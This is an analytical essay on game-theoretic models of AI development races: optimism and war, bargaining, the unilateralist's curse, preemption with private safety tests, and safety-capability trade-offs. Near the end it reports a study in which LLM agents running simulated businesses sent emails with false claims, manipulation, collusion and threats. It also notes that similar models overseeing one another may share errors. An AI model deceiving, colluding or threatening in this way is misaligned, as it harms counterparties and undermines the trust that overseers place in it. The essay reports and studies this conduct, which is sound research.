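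Removing one side's optimism can even start a race. Suppose both developers have copycat results, and B now learns A's result as well as its own. B sees that the odds are even and does not want to race. A still knows only its own result, but it knows that B is fully informed. Even with a breakthrough, B would not deploy against a copycat, because it would know that A could copy it. That is the one race that favours A, and A can no longer count on B to start it. A's decision therefore matters whatever B's result is, so A is now right to act on its naive estimate of 56.7%, and it deploys. Seven of the nine pairs now lead to a race. Fey and Ramsay report the general result that wherever both sides are optimistic, fully informing one of them leads to war.

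### A race without any optimists

Fey and Ramsay's second example has no optimists. In AI terms, each developer has a two-thirds chance of a sound result and a one-third chance of a weak one. A developer with a sound result beats one with a weak result 65% of the time, and developers with the same result are evenly matched. A race now lowers each side's payoff by 10.

Judging only by its own result, a sound developer puts its chance of winning at 55% and expects a payoff of 45 from a race, while a weak one puts its chance at 40% and expects 30. Both prefer the 50 they would get from restraint, so there is an equilibrium in which everyone holds back.

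In another equilibrium, every sound developer deploys. If A expects B to deploy unless B is weak, A's decision matters only when B is weak. If A is sound, it would then win 65% of the time, for an expected payoff of 55, so it deploys. B reasons the same way. A weak developer's decision matters only against another weak developer, where its expected payoff from deploying would be 40, so it holds back. A race therefore occurs unless both are weak, so its probability is 8/9. The same two equilibria exist at any cost between 5 and 15.

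Every developer does worse in the second equilibrium. A sound one expects 45 instead of 50, and a weak one expects about 33. Neither deploys to get a head start, since the example gives no advantage to whoever starts the race. Each deploys because it takes the other's restraint as a sign of weakness, and given how the other behaves, that inference is correct. Naive developers would have held back, because they would have considered only their 55% estimate and the cost of racing. Drawing inferences from the rival's behaviour protected developers when both had to agree to a contest, but when one can deploy alone, it can lead them into a race that neither wanted.

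The two equilibria involve the same systems, test results and costs, and differ only in what each developer expects of the other. A delay suggests a weak product if only weak developers delay, but not if everyone in the industry routinely finishes testing. What a delay implies about safety is a separate question.

### When is restraint safe?

The two examples illustrate a general theorem about contests that either side can start. In Fey and Ramsay's model, every equilibrium carries some risk of war if and only if at least one side could receive information that would make it optimistic. The theorem covers pure strategies, in which each side always responds to a given test result with the same action.

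The proof has two halves. The first shows that if some possible result would make A optimistic, every equilibrium carries some risk of a race. Suppose there were an equilibrium without that risk. B would never deploy, whatever its result, so A would learn nothing from B's restraint. A's naive estimate would then be the right one to use, and A would do better by deploying when it got the optimistic result, so this could not be an equilibrium.

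For the second half, suppose no possible result would make either developer optimistic, and suppose both hold back whatever their results. Again, a developer learns nothing from its rival's restraint, so it has only its naive estimate to go on, and by that estimate it prefers restraint. Neither developer has a reason to deploy, so the peaceful outcome is an equilibrium.

The second half guarantees only that a peaceful equilibrium exists. The developers might not reach it, as the example of the sound and weak developers showed. If both choose at the same time, there is always also an equilibrium in which everyone deploys, because neither can prevent the race by holding back alone.

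The first half also does not imply that the risk is large. Suppose in the first example only 1% of results are breakthroughs and the rest are split evenly between the other two kinds. A developer with a breakthrough is still optimistic and deploys, so the theorem applies, but a race occurs only about 2% of the time.

Raising the cost of a race can make restraint possible without making it certain. With the original probabilities, a cost of 7 leaves nobody optimistic, since 56.7 − 7 is just under 50, and a peaceful equilibrium appears. But a developer with a breakthrough still deploys if it expects rivals with breakthroughs to deploy, because it has a 60% chance of winning in the cases where its choice matters, and 60 − 7 is 53. The equilibrium in which developers with breakthroughs deploy disappears only when the cost exceeds 10. A penalty just high enough to remove optimism might therefore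 fail to stop the race.

A second theorem shows that mutual optimism is never necessary. If an equilibrium includes races, at least one occurs when the developers aren't both optimistic. Suppose instead that races occurred only when both were optimistic. A's naive estimate averages over the cases with a race and those without. In the cases without a race, A could have started one and chose not to, so on average those cases don't favour racing. A's optimism must therefore come from the cases with a race, where A must on average expect more from racing than from restraint. The same holds for B. But the race is wasteful, so they can't both gain on average from the same set of races. The theorem also covers the imperfect reasoners for whom the 2007 result held, such as the executive who learns nothing from a missing report.

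In 2011, Fey and Ramsay concluded that mutual optimism and war were "just coincidental." In their 2019 revision, *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, they wrote more cautiously that the relationship seen in some cases "may be just coincidental." The caution is justified because the association in the first example is systematic, since a race has two chances to start when both sides are optimistic. The theorem also guarantees only one possible race without mutual optimism, and that case might be rare. Both versions call optimism on one side the better marker for war. That conclusion is more useful for AI, because correcting one developer's inflated view of its lead doesn't make the other one safe.

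### When the rivals can bargain

In these examples, restraint always gives each side half. Governments negotiating over AI might instead offer each other better terms. Slantchev and Tarar use a bargaining model to argue that optimism on both sides does matter.

Suppose two governments, S and D, dispute how to share benefits worth 100. D is unhappy with its present share and has tested its own AI system, but S hasn't seen the results. S makes one final offer, and if D rejects it, the two race. D's chance of winning the full 100 is 75% if its system is strong and 25% if it is weak. Racing reduces each side's payoff by 10, so D will accept no less than 65 if its system is strong, but as little as 15 if it is weak.

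S can offer 65, which D always accepts, and keep 35. Or it can offer 15 and keep 85 if D is weak. If D is strong, it refuses, and S expects 25 − 10 = 15 from the race. Let q be the probability that D is strong. The low offer is worth 85(1 − q) + 15q = 85 − 70q to S, which is more than 35 when q is below about 0.71. Slantchev and Tarar give the general threshold as

k = (pₕ − p_w) / (pₕ − p_w + c_D + c_S),

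where pₕ and p_w are D's chances of winning when strong and when weak, and c_D and c_S are the two sides' costs. In the example, k = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 0.71. S makes the low offer whenever q is below k. This is the risk-return trade-off: S accepts some danger of a race in return for a better deal if there is none.

| Chance that D is strong (q) | S's own chance of winning | S's best offer | Chance of a race |
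|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 35% | 65 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 15 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 55% | 15 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 15 | 10% |

Slantchev and Tarar call S optimistic when q is below k, and D optimistic when it is strong. A race then occurs exactly when both are optimistic. They also argue that starting a race takes both sides, even though D makes the final decision. Either side could have prevented it, S by making a generous offer or D by accepting a poor one.

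If these definitions are sound, the model supports the third premise. The danger of a race comes from combining a strong D with an optimistic S. A pessimistic S offers a strong D enough to prevent a race, and a weak D accepts the low offer that an optimistic S makes.

Fey and Ramsay's objection that mutual optimism requires both sides to have private information is partly a dispute about a word. Their other objections are more substantial. One is that the definition of optimism is circular, because S counts as optimistic when q is below k, and k is the point at which S starts making offers that risk war. The table supports this objection. At q = 0.7, S counts as optimistic even though it thinks D is probably strong and puts its own chance of winning a race at only 40%. It would be more natural to say that S is gambling on D accepting a low offer.

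Fey and Ramsay's definition, which doesn't refer to S's offer, gives a different answer. They call bargaining rivals mutually optimistic when the values they place on fighting add up to more than the whole prize. At q = 0.7, S values a race at 30 and a strong D values it at 65. These add up to 95, so some split would satisfy both, but S makes the low offer and a strong D refuses it. Mutual optimism by this definition requires q below 0.6, but a strong D also races when q is between 0.6 and 0.71.

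Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, add that once S is willing to gamble, more optimism makes a race less likely. In the last column of the table, the risk is highest just below the threshold, where S is least confident, and falls as S becomes surer that D is weak. This doesn't refute Slantchev and Tarar's claim, which is about whether S gambles at all. But it means the most confident negotiators aren't the most likely to end up in a race, mainly because their confidence is usually right.

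The same paper also gives S a little private information of its own. With a very small probability, S is slightly stronger than usual. Under a standard rule for how D interprets unexpected offers, there is then no equilibrium in which war occurs exactly when D is strong. A slightly stronger S would prove its strength by demanding more. If a weak D always gave in to that demand, an ordinary S would make it too, so a weak D must sometimes refuse and fight. Strictly speaking, this refutes the claim that mutual optimism is necessary. But the chance of these extra wars shrinks to zero as S's private information does, so Slantchev and Tarar's result remains a good approximation when one side knows far more than the other.

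Mutual optimism is a poor approximation of when war occurs if both sides know a lot that the other doesn't, which is more typical of AI developers. In another of the 2016 models, each country's strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The proposer's chance of winning is 1/2 plus a quarter of the difference between its strength and its opponent's, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Only 2% of the possible pairs are mutually optimistic in the sense that no split would satisfy both, yet the equilibrium formulas imply that about 75% of pairs go to war. This is because proposers signal their strength by demanding more, and moderately strong opponents find those demands too large to accept.

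Slantchev and Tarar have a better answer to the objection that optimism would vanish before the fighting starts. When D can only be strong or weak, a refusal proves that it is strong, and S would like to make a better offer. With three levels of strength, S can learn correctly from a refusal and still want to make an offer that D might refuse. Suppose D would win 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, and costs are as before. S first offers 15, which only the weakest D accepts. After a refusal, S puts the chance that D has the strongest system at about 48%. If S could make one more final offer, it would offer 40, which the strongest D would refuse.

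Slantchev and Tarar's model is the strongest argument for the third premise, and it fits governments negotiating a pause. It supports the premise much less when two companies are choosing release dates, because neither company makes the other an offer to accept or reject.

### More developers

The number of developers matters too, even if they aren't competing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several agents who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take some action alone. Each independently estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, however pessimistic the average is. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done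 the same, and only one of them had to think it harmless for it to happen.

In their model, each estimate is the true value V plus a random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, an agent correctly refrains from a harmful action with probability F(−V). All N agents refrain with probability F(−V)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose releasing a certain AI system has a true value of −1, and developers' errors in estimating that value follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then refrains from releasing it about 84% of the time.

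| Developers able to release it | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

No developer in this calculation is biased, selfish or expecting to beat anyone. Each is estimating whether release is worthwhile, and all their estimates could be high without contradiction, so the calculation doesn't describe mutual optimism about winning. In a contest for a single prize, each extra competitor also lowers the others' chances, which could make some of them more cautious. But the underlying mechanism is the same as in the first example, where a second optimist mattered only as another party that might act.

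Agents who understand the problem can correct for it without talking to each other. Each should ask what true value to expect if its estimate were the highest, just as a careful bidder at an auction bids less to avoid the winner's curse. Bostrom and colleagues work out the best rule for a case in which true values are also normally distributed around zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. For four developers, raising the threshold to 1 cuts the chance of releasing the harmful system from 50% to 9%. It also lowers the chance that anyone releases a system with a true value of +1, but only from 99.9% to 94%.

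The curse reverses when every agent has a veto. If four governments must all approve a release with a true value of +1, the government with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and there is a 50% chance that at least one wrongly refuses. An agreement that requires unanimous approval prevents wasteful races between careful rivals, but it can also block releases that would benefit everyone.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts it matters in most areas of life. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. Markets also depend on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong argues that the curse matters most where society has no such protection: small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields, and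 new technologies. He gives future AI as an example of all three. He also thinks a large technology company has more reason for caution than a small one, because it can release a product to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to reverse it.

### Where the comparison with war breaks down

Fey and Ramsay's reasoning assumes that once one side acts, the other's choice makes no difference. This holds in their games, where one country's attack puts both at war. But if one AI developer releases its system, its rival can still finish its tests and release later, or never release at all, and in a product market that choice usually affects the outcome.

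Suppose that, in the first example, a developer that deploys while its rival is still testing takes g points of the market from that rival. Deploying then improves a developer's position by g whatever the rival does, since it either gains a head start or denies one to the rival. A copycat developer previously held back because by deploying it would lose 5 in two cases out of three, or 3.3 on average. Once g exceeds 3.3, it deploys, and so does a developer with an ordinary result. Preemption therefore leads every pair to race, including pairs in which neither side is optimistic.

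The follower may have the advantage instead, perhaps because it can learn from the first release which faults matter and what customers want. If waiting is worth more than 3.3 points, even a developer with a breakthrough holds back. The same private results can therefore lead every developer to deploy, or none, depending on whether the leader or the follower has an advantage of a few points. In a real AI market, it may be hard to tell even which one has the advantage.

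The model also assumes that each country bears its own cost of war, whoever starts it, and takes that cost into account. Some AI harms work this way, such as an accident that leads to a ban on both developers' products, but much of the harm might fall on the public. Adding a public loss of 100 to every race in the example would change neither developer's decision, because neither bears that loss. The developers could then be right about their chances and still release far too early for society.

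Harm may also grow with each release. If A has already deployed an untested system, a second one from B could double the number of dangerous systems in use, so B's restraint would still protect people. In the war games, by contrast, one side's restraint has no value once the other side has acted.

Finally, each side in these games decides only once, but a developer that holds back this week can decide again next week, after seeing whether its rival held back.

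## What a private test result is worth once a rival has held back

Suppose Developer A has a powerful new system, and its safety tests have found nothing wrong. Developer B has been working on a similar system for just as long but hasn't released it. B may be behind, or it may have found a dangerous fault that A's system could share. What A should do depends on which explanation is more likely, and on how much of any problem B found would apply to A's system.

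### One delay, two conclusions

Suppose there is a 30% chance that current training methods produce a dangerous fault, in which case both systems have it. Each developer runs its own test, which finds the fault 60% of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. If A's test finds nothing, A's estimate of the risk falls from 30% to 0.3 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.3 × 0.6), or about 14.6%.

B's system is equally likely to be strong or weak, and B deploys only if the system is strong and its test was clean. B therefore holds back half the time after a clean test and always after a bad one. If the fault exists, B holds back with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.5. After its own clean test and B's delay, A should put the risk at

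0.12 × 0.8 / (0.12 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 21.5%.

Had B deployed, A could have inferred that B's test was clean too, and the risk would have fallen to about 6.4%.

The same delay raises the chance that B's system is weak from 50% to about 92%. A is now more confident that it is ahead but less confident that its own system is safe. Under the 20% threshold from Choi and colleagues' single-firm example, A would have deployed after its own clean test, but B's delay gives it a reason to keep testing, even if A were sure to win the whole market.

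How much A should learn depends on how often B would have waited anyway.

| Chance that B holds back after a clean test | A's estimate of the risk after B's delay |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14.6% |
| 90% | 15.5% |
| 50% | 21.5% |
| 25% | 32.4% |
| 10% | 52.3% |
| 0% | 100% |

As with the lead, a delay is no evidence about safety if everyone routinely finishes testing. But if B usually releases a system the week it passes, a month's delay is alarming.

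Strategic inference removed the rivals' confidence in the dice game, but it can also make rivals more confident that they are ahead. Suppose both systems are strong and both tests found the fault. Each developer holds back without knowing why the other did. A initially put the chance that B's system was weak at 50%, and B's delay raises this to 62.5%. If two strong systems are evenly matched, A's estimate of its chance of being ahead rises from 75% to about 81%. B reasons the same way, so their estimates add up to more than 160%. Yet neither deploys, because each knows about the fault.

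### A race to launch one risky project

The Bayes example took B's behaviour as given. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, work out how firms would behave if each knew the other was drawing the same kind of inference.

In their model, several firms can launch a project that is either good for all of them or bad for all of them. The first to launch pays a cost it can't recover, and earns 1 if the project is good and nothing if it is bad. The others get nothing. Before any firm launches, each runs its own tests. Only a bad project can fail them, and it eventually will, so a longer record without failures is stronger evidence that the project is good. A firm that sees a failure abandons the project permanently.

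Suppose there are two firms and the project has an even chance of being good. Launching costs 0.7, so a launch breaks even when the chance that the project is good reaches 70%. If the project is bad, each firm's tests would expose it at a rate of 0.8 a year. Let m be the probability that one firm's tests would have missed a bad project so far.

If the firms must publish failures, each learns from both sets of tests. The chance that the project is good is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5m²), which reaches 70% after about 6.4 months. Both firms try to launch at that moment. Each would prefer to wait until launching was profitable, but its rival would then launch first.

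If failures stay private, each firm can judge only from its own clean record. The chance is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5m), which reaches 70% after about 12.7 months, twice as long as when failures are public.

From then on, the winner's curse applies. Suppose both firms planned to launch at 12.7 months, with chance deciding a tie. If the project was good, A would win half the time. If it was bad, B might already have seen a failure and dropped out, and A would then win for certain. Winning would therefore be evidence that the project was bad, and would lower A's estimate of the chance that it was good from 70% to about 60%. A would do better to launch slightly earlier, because it would then win whether or not B had dropped out, and winning would not be evidence either way.

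No fixed launch date works for both firms, so in equilibrium each picks a date at random from 12.7 months onwards. As time passes, A's clean tests make the project look better and B's failure to launch makes it look worse, and the two effects cancel exactly. After about 20 months, A's estimate would be 79% based on its own tests alone. But there is a 50% chance that B would have launched by then if it had seen no failure, and accounting for this brings A's estimate back down to 70%.

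As a result, neither firm expects any profit, however promising its tests. If a firm could profit by launching on a given date, its rival would have reason to launch just before then. The firms aren't mistaken about the project or their chances of winning, so this race involves no mutual optimism.

Publishing failures also doesn't change the firms' combined expected profit. Under either rule, some firm always launches a good project eventually, and in the example, some firm launches a bad project about 43% of the time. Publishing gives the firms better information at any given date, but they respond by launching sooner.

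This result depends on society weighing success and failure as the firms do. If a bad launch would also harm the public, society would want later launches and so prefer that failures stay private. Bobtcheff and colleagues suggest that this could be an argument against mandatory disclosure. In their model, however, keeping failures private only postpones the harm, because the chance that a bad project is eventually launched stays the same.

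A single owner of both firms would wait past the earliest date at which a launch breaks even. When failures are public, the competing firms launch on exactly that date, which is too early to maximize their joint profit. When failures are private, their launch dates are spread over the following months and years, so some launches could come later than the single owner would choose.

The assumption that the winner takes everything is also extreme. If the follower earned 0.1 from a good project, both firms would wait until they were about 78% sure the project was good. They would also make a profit, because neither would be as afraid of coming second.

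### Would a real developer notice the curse?

A developer that ignored its rival's decision to hold back would be too ready to launch. The usual evidence for this kind of mistake comes from auctions for a prize worth the same to every bidder. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) analyses an experiment by Avery and Kagel in which two bidders each see a number between 1 and 4, and the prize is worth the sum of the two. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid.

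A bidder who sees a 2 expects the other number to be 2.5 on average, and so might bid 4.5. If both bidders bid this way, the one who saw the 2 wins only when the other number is below 2. The prize is then worth 3.5 on average, but the winner pays an average of 4.

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) compares how people and language models bid in auctions of this general kind. When winners paid their own bids, people missed a profit-based benchmark by 47.6%, and the reasoning model GPT-5-mini missed it by 30.2%. When winners paid the second-highest bid, people missed it by 18.2% and GPT-5-mini by 14.8%. A developer has more time and better advice than a bidder in a laboratory, but it has to notice that a release didn't happen, which is harder to see.

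### When one firm is more secretive

Disclosure does matter when one firm discloses more than the other. Suppose B publishes every failure and A publishes none. B sees only its own tests, so it still won't launch before 12.7 months. A sees both firms' failures, so if neither firm has had one by then, A is about 84% sure that the project is good.

A can wait for this extra evidence because B isn't yet confident enough to launch. A's expected profit rises from zero to about 0.086, while B's stays at zero. If there is no penalty for delay and the follower gets nothing, the paper's formulas imply that the chance of anyone launching a bad project falls from 43% to about 18%. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that the firms' combined profit is highest when their disclosure policies are as different as possible.

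For AI, this means an information advantage can slow a race down. A developer that knows its rival can't yet justify a launch has time to keep testing. It has that time only if the rival really is unready. A developer that was wrong about this might wait too long and lose the market.

### Rivals who hide their progress

In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) model a race between two firms, neither of which knows how far the other has got. Each firm's invention improves in unpredictable jumps, and each firm pays to stay in the race, which ends when one of them patents. In the equilibrium the paper studies, a firm patents once its invention is valuable enough, and the value it requires falls over time.

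If B hasn't patented, its invention must still be worth less than this threshold. Suppose that by now 80% of firms in B's position would have an invention below the threshold, and 50% would have one worth less than 60. Once A sees that B hasn't patented, A should be more confident that it is ahead, because the chance that B's invention is worth less than 60 rises from 50% to 50/80, or 62.5%.

A long delay limits how far ahead B can be, but it also makes B more likely to be about to patent. As time passes, B has had more chances to improve its invention, and the threshold for patenting has fallen. Very late in the race, each firm acts as if its rival's next improvement, however small, will end the race.

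If both firms could see each other's progress, fear of being beaten would make each willing to patent a less valuable invention, which would increase the other's fear and shorten the race. Secrecy slows this process because neither firm knows how close the other is. Even so, late in the race the firms patent inventions that a joint owner would have kept improving.

Secrecy therefore delays action in both models, but for different reasons. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's race, it hides how soon a rival might move. In the race to launch one risky project, it also hides bad news about the project. Bobtcheff and colleagues point out that Hopenhayn and Squintani's firms face no winner's curse, because a rival's private information is irrelevant to the value of a firm's own invention.

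A rival's delay is therefore encouraging when the private results concern who is ahead, but discouraging when they concern a safety risk that both systems share. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' position in the race influenced how often they chose unsafe development, so a developer that takes its rival's delay as a sign that it is ahead may feel less pressure to cut corners.

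But a developer can also hold a system back because it is too capable. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) assumes that dangerous findings are more common in more advanced projects. If so, B's delay could mean that B is ahead and has found a danger that A's weaker system doesn't yet pose. A would then be wrong to feel encouraged about its lead, and its own system might pose the same danger later.

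### When a rival gives up

A learns something different if B publicly abandons its project than if B merely fails to act. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) studies two firms looking for the same invention. Each firm has private information about how easy the invention is to find and can see only whether the other is still searching.

As long as its rival B stays in the race, A infers that B's information is fairly encouraging, which makes A more willing to stay too. If B leaves, A can work out how weak B's information was. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and searching costs 2 a month, so that A should continue only if its chance of success that month is at least 2%. While B is searching, A might put the chance at 2.1%. If B's departure lowers that estimate to 1.6%, A should leave at once and will wish it had left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani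 call this the survivor's curse.

In a 2007 version of the paper, Moscarini and Squintani show that the two firms can quit almost together when their private information is similar, even if one has much lower costs or much more to gain. Each is encouraged by the other's presence, and both stay too long. If their information differs a lot, the more pessimistic firm quits too early.

Something similar happens in drug development. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Krieger, which found that when a pharmaceutical company dropped out of a race, rivals using a similar technology became more likely to stop their own projects. The bad news about the technology outweighed the better chance of winning that came with less competition.

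AI developers often can't tell whether a silent rival has shelved its model or is preparing to launch it. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) includes this uncertainty in its model of two firms, where a firm that has heard nothing may be racing a rival that has already stopped. Akcigit and Liu (2011), in *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation*, observe that firms keep their dead ends secret because they benefit when competitors work in the wrong direction.

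### How much of the risk do developers share?

B's delay is bad news for A only if A's system could have the same fault. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the two systems share their faults, and that otherwise each has an independent 30% risk. B's delay then raises A's estimate of the risk from 14.6% to about 17.9%, still below the 20% at which A would stop. In this example, B's delay changes A's decision only if the chance of shared faults is above about 79%.

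Two firms can share the consequences of a disaster without their systems sharing a fault. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster ends both firms' profits, whichever of them caused it. A therefore has a reason to care whether B's system is safe, but a bad test result for B wouldn't make A's own system any more dangerous. If the systems' faults were separate, A could even be relieved that B had held a dangerous system back.

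Evidence on how similar AI systems are is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more correlated between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different architectures. This suggests that leading developers' models may share more weaknesses than weaker developers' models do. But models that give the same wrong answers to test questions may not share dangerous faults.

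*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines behaviour closer to a safety problem, using simulations in which 13 leading models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year and emailed one another. About 12.6% of the 2,583 emails contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. The rate averaged 15.2% for Anthropic's models, 11.9% for Google's and 11.2% for OpenAI's, but individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%. The typical spread among one company's models was more than four times the spread between the company averages.

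The similar averages suggest that the problem is common to the industry. But if versions from the same company differ this much, B's bad result with its newest model may be weak evidence about A's newest model. Neither inference is secure, because the study had only three to five models from each of these companies and some models sent few emails. Even models with similar rates may fail for different reasons or in different situations.

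A developer could get a better answer by asking what the two systems have in common. A fault caused by a widely used training method is likely to affect both, while one caused by a single company's data or an error in its code probably affects only that company's system. The developer can't tell from B's silence which kind of fault B has found, if any.

### Do the tests measure what the models assume?

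In the Bayes example and in the race to launch one project, a bad result proves that something is wrong, but real safety tests are much less conclusive. In one common method, a language model scores another model's answers for coherence and alignment, and an answer counts as misaligned if its coherence score is high enough and its alignment score is low enough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the reported rate of misalignment depends on both cut-offs, which researchers choose.

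The choice of grader also affects the result. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that an earlier grader flagged murder in its scenarios about twice as often as it should have. In another comparison, measured misbehavior was 0.083 higher in one group of models than in another, but the gap shrank to 0.002 when the researchers measured both groups together. A gap of 0.083 between A's result and B's might therefore come only from differences in when and how the two companies ran their tests.

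*Position* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a bad score always means a dangerous model. It tested models trained on harmless data about aesthetic preferences and on crude but non-malicious data about bodily waste. The usual test classed 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers as misaligned, compared with 4% in an earlier study of a model trained on deliberately harmful code. The rates alone can't show whether harmless data can cause real misalignment or the test flags some harmless behaviour.

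False alarms make A's clean test less reassuring and B's delay less worrying. If a safe system failed the test 20% of the time, A's clean result would lower the risk only to 17.6%. B's delay would then raise it to 22.2%, an increase of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 6.9 without false alarms.

The example also assumes that the two tests miss faults independently. If A and B use similar tests, both may miss the same faults. In the extreme case where the tests always succeed or fail together, A's clean result means that B's was clean too, so B's choice to delay or deploy gives A no new information about the risk. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that similar AI systems can be poor at overseeing one another because they share errors. Developers that use similar models to grade their tests could have this problem without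 knowing it.

The firms in Bobtcheff and colleagues' model learn simply by waiting, whereas a real developer must choose to spend time and staff on an evaluation. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) studies players who can gather evidence first or act at once. Acting at once becomes more attractive if the rival is gathering evidence, because the player can then be sure of moving first. A developer that believes its rival is still testing may therefore be tempted to skip its own tests. If the rival is still testing, its silence reflects an unfinished test rather than a bad result or a weak system.

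## Does expecting to win make a developer hurry or take more care?

In Fey and Ramsay's examples, a developer that holds back gets half the prize however strong its system is, so a better chance of winning makes racing more attractive without changing the value of holding back. But a developer that spends three more months on testing usually stays in the race and may still win. Optimism about winning then raises the value of waiting as well as the value of hurrying. If optimism raises the value of waiting more, the fourth premise, that optimism about winning brings deployment forward, is false.

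*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race. When each developer in the model knows only its own capability, those most confident of winning take the most care.

### A race in which safety costs speed

In one model of the race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that s is subtracted because capability is how quickly a team could develop the technology without any precautions, and precautions slow it down.

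The winner's system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. Losing to a safe rival is therefore as bad as a disaster when enmity is full (e = 1) and as good as winning safely when there is none (e = 0).

If there are n teams and each knows only its own capability x, each sets its safety in equilibrium at

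s(x) = x / (en − e + 1),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. For two teams with full enmity, this is half the team's capability.

The two-team result is easy to check when µ = 2. Suppose B sets its safety at half its capability. B's score is then also half its capability, so as far as A knows, it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If A has capability x and chooses safety s, its score is x − s, which is also its chance of winning. A must both win and avoid a disaster, so its expected payoff is s(x − s). This is highest at s = x/2, which is the rule B follows, so neither team can gain by changing.

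A's chance of winning is then also x/2. A developer that thinks it has a 90% chance of winning accepts a 10% risk of disaster if it wins, while one that thinks it has a 30% chance accepts a 70% risk.

### Confident rivals and doubtful rivals

Suppose A's capability is 1.8 and B's is 1.6. From its own private results, A puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and B puts its chance at 0.8, which add up to 1.7. A wins, and the risk of disaster is 10%. If their capabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, they put their chances at 0.3 and 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 70%.

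The first pair is mutually optimistic only if both developers would also choose the race over restraint. Suppose restraint means agreeing to take every precaution and share the benefits equally, which would be worth 0.5 to each. The race is worth x²/4 to a developer with capability x, so the first pair expects 0.81 and 0.64 from it, and both prefer to race. The second pair expects only 0.09 and 0.04, so both would prefer restraint. A developer is optimistic if its capability is above about 1.41. If no such agreement is available and every pair has to race, the average risks are as follows.

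| Number of optimists | Share of all pairs | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 9% | 10% |
| One | 41% | 15% |
| None | 50% | 53% |

Races are safest when both developers expect to win, because a developer suffers the consequences of its shortcuts only if it wins. A likely winner that cuts safety endangers a success it would probably have had anyway, while a developer with little chance of winning has little to lose.

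Armstrong and colleagues count only the danger from the winner's system. If the loser also released its system, with the same precautions and an independent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 28% for the confident pair and 94% for the doubtful pair. The doubtful pair also remains riskier when there is less enmity. At e = 0.5, its risk falls to 60% and the confident pair's falls to zero.

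### When each knows the other's capability

If capabilities are public, confidence no longer keeps safety high in the first pair. Suppose A, at 1.8, still set its safety at 0.9, for a score of 0.9. B, at 1.6, could then win with a safety level just below 0.7. To prevent this, A has to cut its safety to 0.2, the size of its lead. B could then overtake A only by giving up all precautions, which would be pointless because disaster would be certain. More generally, the winner's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

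Both pairs have a lead of 0.2, so the risk is 80% for both. A knows it will win but takes very little care, because any extra precaution would let B overtake it. A lead of 1 or more would allow complete safety.

Averaged over all pairs, the risk is 1/3 with private knowledge and 5/12 with public knowledge. If no developer knows any capability, including its own, the risk is zero. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only if a small lead in performance strongly affects who wins.

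The case with no knowledge also shows that confidence alone doesn't determine safety. Two developers with no knowledge each put their chance of winning at one half and take every precaution. Under private knowledge, a developer with the same estimate sets its safety at only 0.5. This is because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning twice as much under private knowledge, since the rivals' scores are closer together.

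In each of these cases, a developer weighs the chance of winning that it already has, P, against the extra chance that each unit of speed would bring, f. Cutting safety by a small amount puts P at risk, and adds f to the chance of a prize that is worth having only if the system is safe. The two effects balance when

s = P / (ef).

### Confident by mistake

Testing the fourth premise means holding one developer's capability fixed and changing only its beliefs, whereas the comparison so far has been between strong and weak developers.

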